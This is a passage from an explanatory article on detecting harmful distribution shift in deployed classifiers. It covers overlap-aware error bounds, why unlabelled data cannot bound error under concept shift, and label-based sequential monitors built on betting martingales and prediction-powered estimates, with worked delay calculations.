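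Mishra and Liu (2025), in *ODD*, noticed that the critic is trained both to agree and to disagree with $h$ on inputs that are common under both distributions. Their overlap-aware version trains another classifier to tell old inputs from new ones and reduces the reward for disagreeing on new inputs that resemble old ones. For ordinary training methods, the average gap between bound and true error fell from 15.3 to 11.9 percentage points. But the share of valid bounds fell from 98.9% to 93.4%, below the 99% that the theory guarantees. Mishra and Liu suspect that their method sometimes overestimates the overlap.

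The extra assumption is also questionable. It requires that, where the distributions overlap, errors make up no larger a share of new inputs than of old ones. In the three-region example, both mixtures contain all three kinds of picture, so everything can count as overlap, but errors rise from 0.57% to 3.66%. The practical algorithm is less vulnerable to this problem than the theory. With equal numbers of old and new pictures, a snow picture has a 91% chance of being new, so the critic would still get most of the reward for disagreeing on it.

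### What unlabelled data cannot reveal

No method based on unlabelled inputs can do without some such assumption. Take a classifier $h$ with two labels, 0 and 1, and imagine two worlds with the same new inputs:

$$\text{World 1:}\quad X \sim Q,\quad Y = h(X),\quad R_Q = 0$$

$$\text{World 2:}\quad X \sim Q,\quad Y = 1-h(X),\quad R_Q = 1$$

Any calculation on the unlabelled inputs gives the same result in both worlds, so an upper limit valid in both must be 100%. Labelled data from before the change don't help if they are also the same in both worlds. The argument holds even when $Q$ equals $P$ and only the correct labels have changed.

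Real concept shifts are usually milder, but just as invisible. If the advertising toolbar that the security company reclassified as malicious is in 2% of files, the error rate of a classifier that still passes it rises by two percentage points. Rosenfeld and Garg accept that error under a shift cannot be bounded without assumptions. They assume, among other things, that the same labelling rule applies to old and new inputs, which excludes the toolbar case. The method by Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues, which estimates the share of shifted inputs while the classifier runs, has the same limit.

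Newly labeled deployment inputs can restore a bound. If an operator draws 300 of them at random, labels them and finds that the classifier made no errors, the ordinary 95% confidence bound on $R_Q$ is 1%. This bound requires no density ratios or critic, and it holds for as long as $Q$ stays the same.

### Watching for errors as labels arrive

To notice when $Q$ changes again, the operator can keep labelling a few inputs and watch the error rate. Recomputing an ordinary confidence bound every day doesn't work, because each check is another chance of a false alarm.

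Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, solve this with imaginary bets. The monitor starts with a wealth of 1 and bets that the error rate is above an acceptable level $\epsilon$. Let $z_i$ be 1 if the classifier got input $i$ wrong and 0 otherwise. After $t$ labels the wealth is

$$M_t = \prod_{i=1}^{t}\big(1+\lambda_i(z_i-\epsilon)\big)$$

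where $\lambda_i$ is the size of the bet, which may depend only on earlier results. As long as the error rate stays at or below $\epsilon$, the bets are fair or unfavourable, and the chance that the wealth ever reaches $1/\delta$ is at most $\delta$. An alarm at a wealth of 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever being false, however long the monitor runs. The method makes no assumption about the kind of shift, so it also detects concept shift.

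Suppose the acceptable error rate is 1% and the pictures come from the new 60/30/10% mixture, where the classifier mislabels 3.66% of them. The best fixed bet for a 3.66% error rate multiplies the wealth by 3.66 after each error and by 0.973 after each correct label. The alarm then comes after an average of 140 to 200 labelled pictures.

The delay is much longer if the shift comes late. If the first 1,000 labelled pictures come from the old mixture, the wealth typically shrinks to about three billionths, and then takes around 1,100 labelled pictures after the change to reach 20. A monitor can lose less by betting less while errors are rare, but it then reacts more slowly at first.

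*Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (2026) proves an upper limit on this kind of delay for a detector that monitors a continuous measurement, which could be the classifier's confidence. One term in the limit grows slightly faster than the square root of the number of inputs before the change, so 100 times as many inputs make that term more than ten times as large. A detector that monitors only confidence can't detect a change in the correct labels.

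An earlier method by Podkopaev and Ramdas tracks the average error rate since deployment. It raises an alarm when a lower limit on that average exceeds an upper limit on the original error rate by more than a chosen tolerance. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) extends the method to models that keep adapting to new inputs. The average responds slowly to changes in the error rate. If a classifier errs on 1% of its first 10,000 inputs and on 5% afterwards, the average takes another 3,333 inputs to reach 2%.

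The newest method is designed to shorten the delay without more labels. In *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) use a second model to predict the labels of many unlabelled inputs, then estimate the error rate from those predictions. They correct this estimate by subtracting the difference between the estimated and true errors on the few inputs with real labels. Bad predictions make the result noisier but don't bias it, so the false-alarm guarantee doesn't depend on the quality of the second model.

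In one test, a classifier sorted small photographs that gradually became noisier. Each step supplied one labelled picture and 15 unlabelled ones. The average error rate passed the permitted limit at step 600. The new method raised the alarm at about step 760 and the labels-only method at about step 800, while a method without any labels never did. In a second test, a language model began to receive harder questions at step 200, and its average error rate passed the limit at step 280. The new method and the labels-only method raised the alarm at about steps 500 and 530, respectively.

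The guessed labels shortened the delay by 12% to 20%, which is useful but modest. In the photograph test, the classifier still processed about 2,560 pictures between crossing the limit and the alarm. Zhang and colleagues allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm by default, and a stricter setting would lengthen the delay. In the language test, replacing the weakest labelling model with GPT-4.1 made the alarm come earlier, on average at step 450 instead of step 509.

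All these step counts assume that the correct label is available right after the decision. If experts need a month to settle whether a file is malicious, the alarm comes at least a month later.

The delay is far longer when errors are rare. Suppose the acceptable rate is one in a million and the true rate rises to ten in a million. With a bet tuned to that rise, each error multiplies the wealth by ten, so the wealth takes at least two errors to reach 20. At the new rate, two errors take an average of 200,000 labelled inputs.
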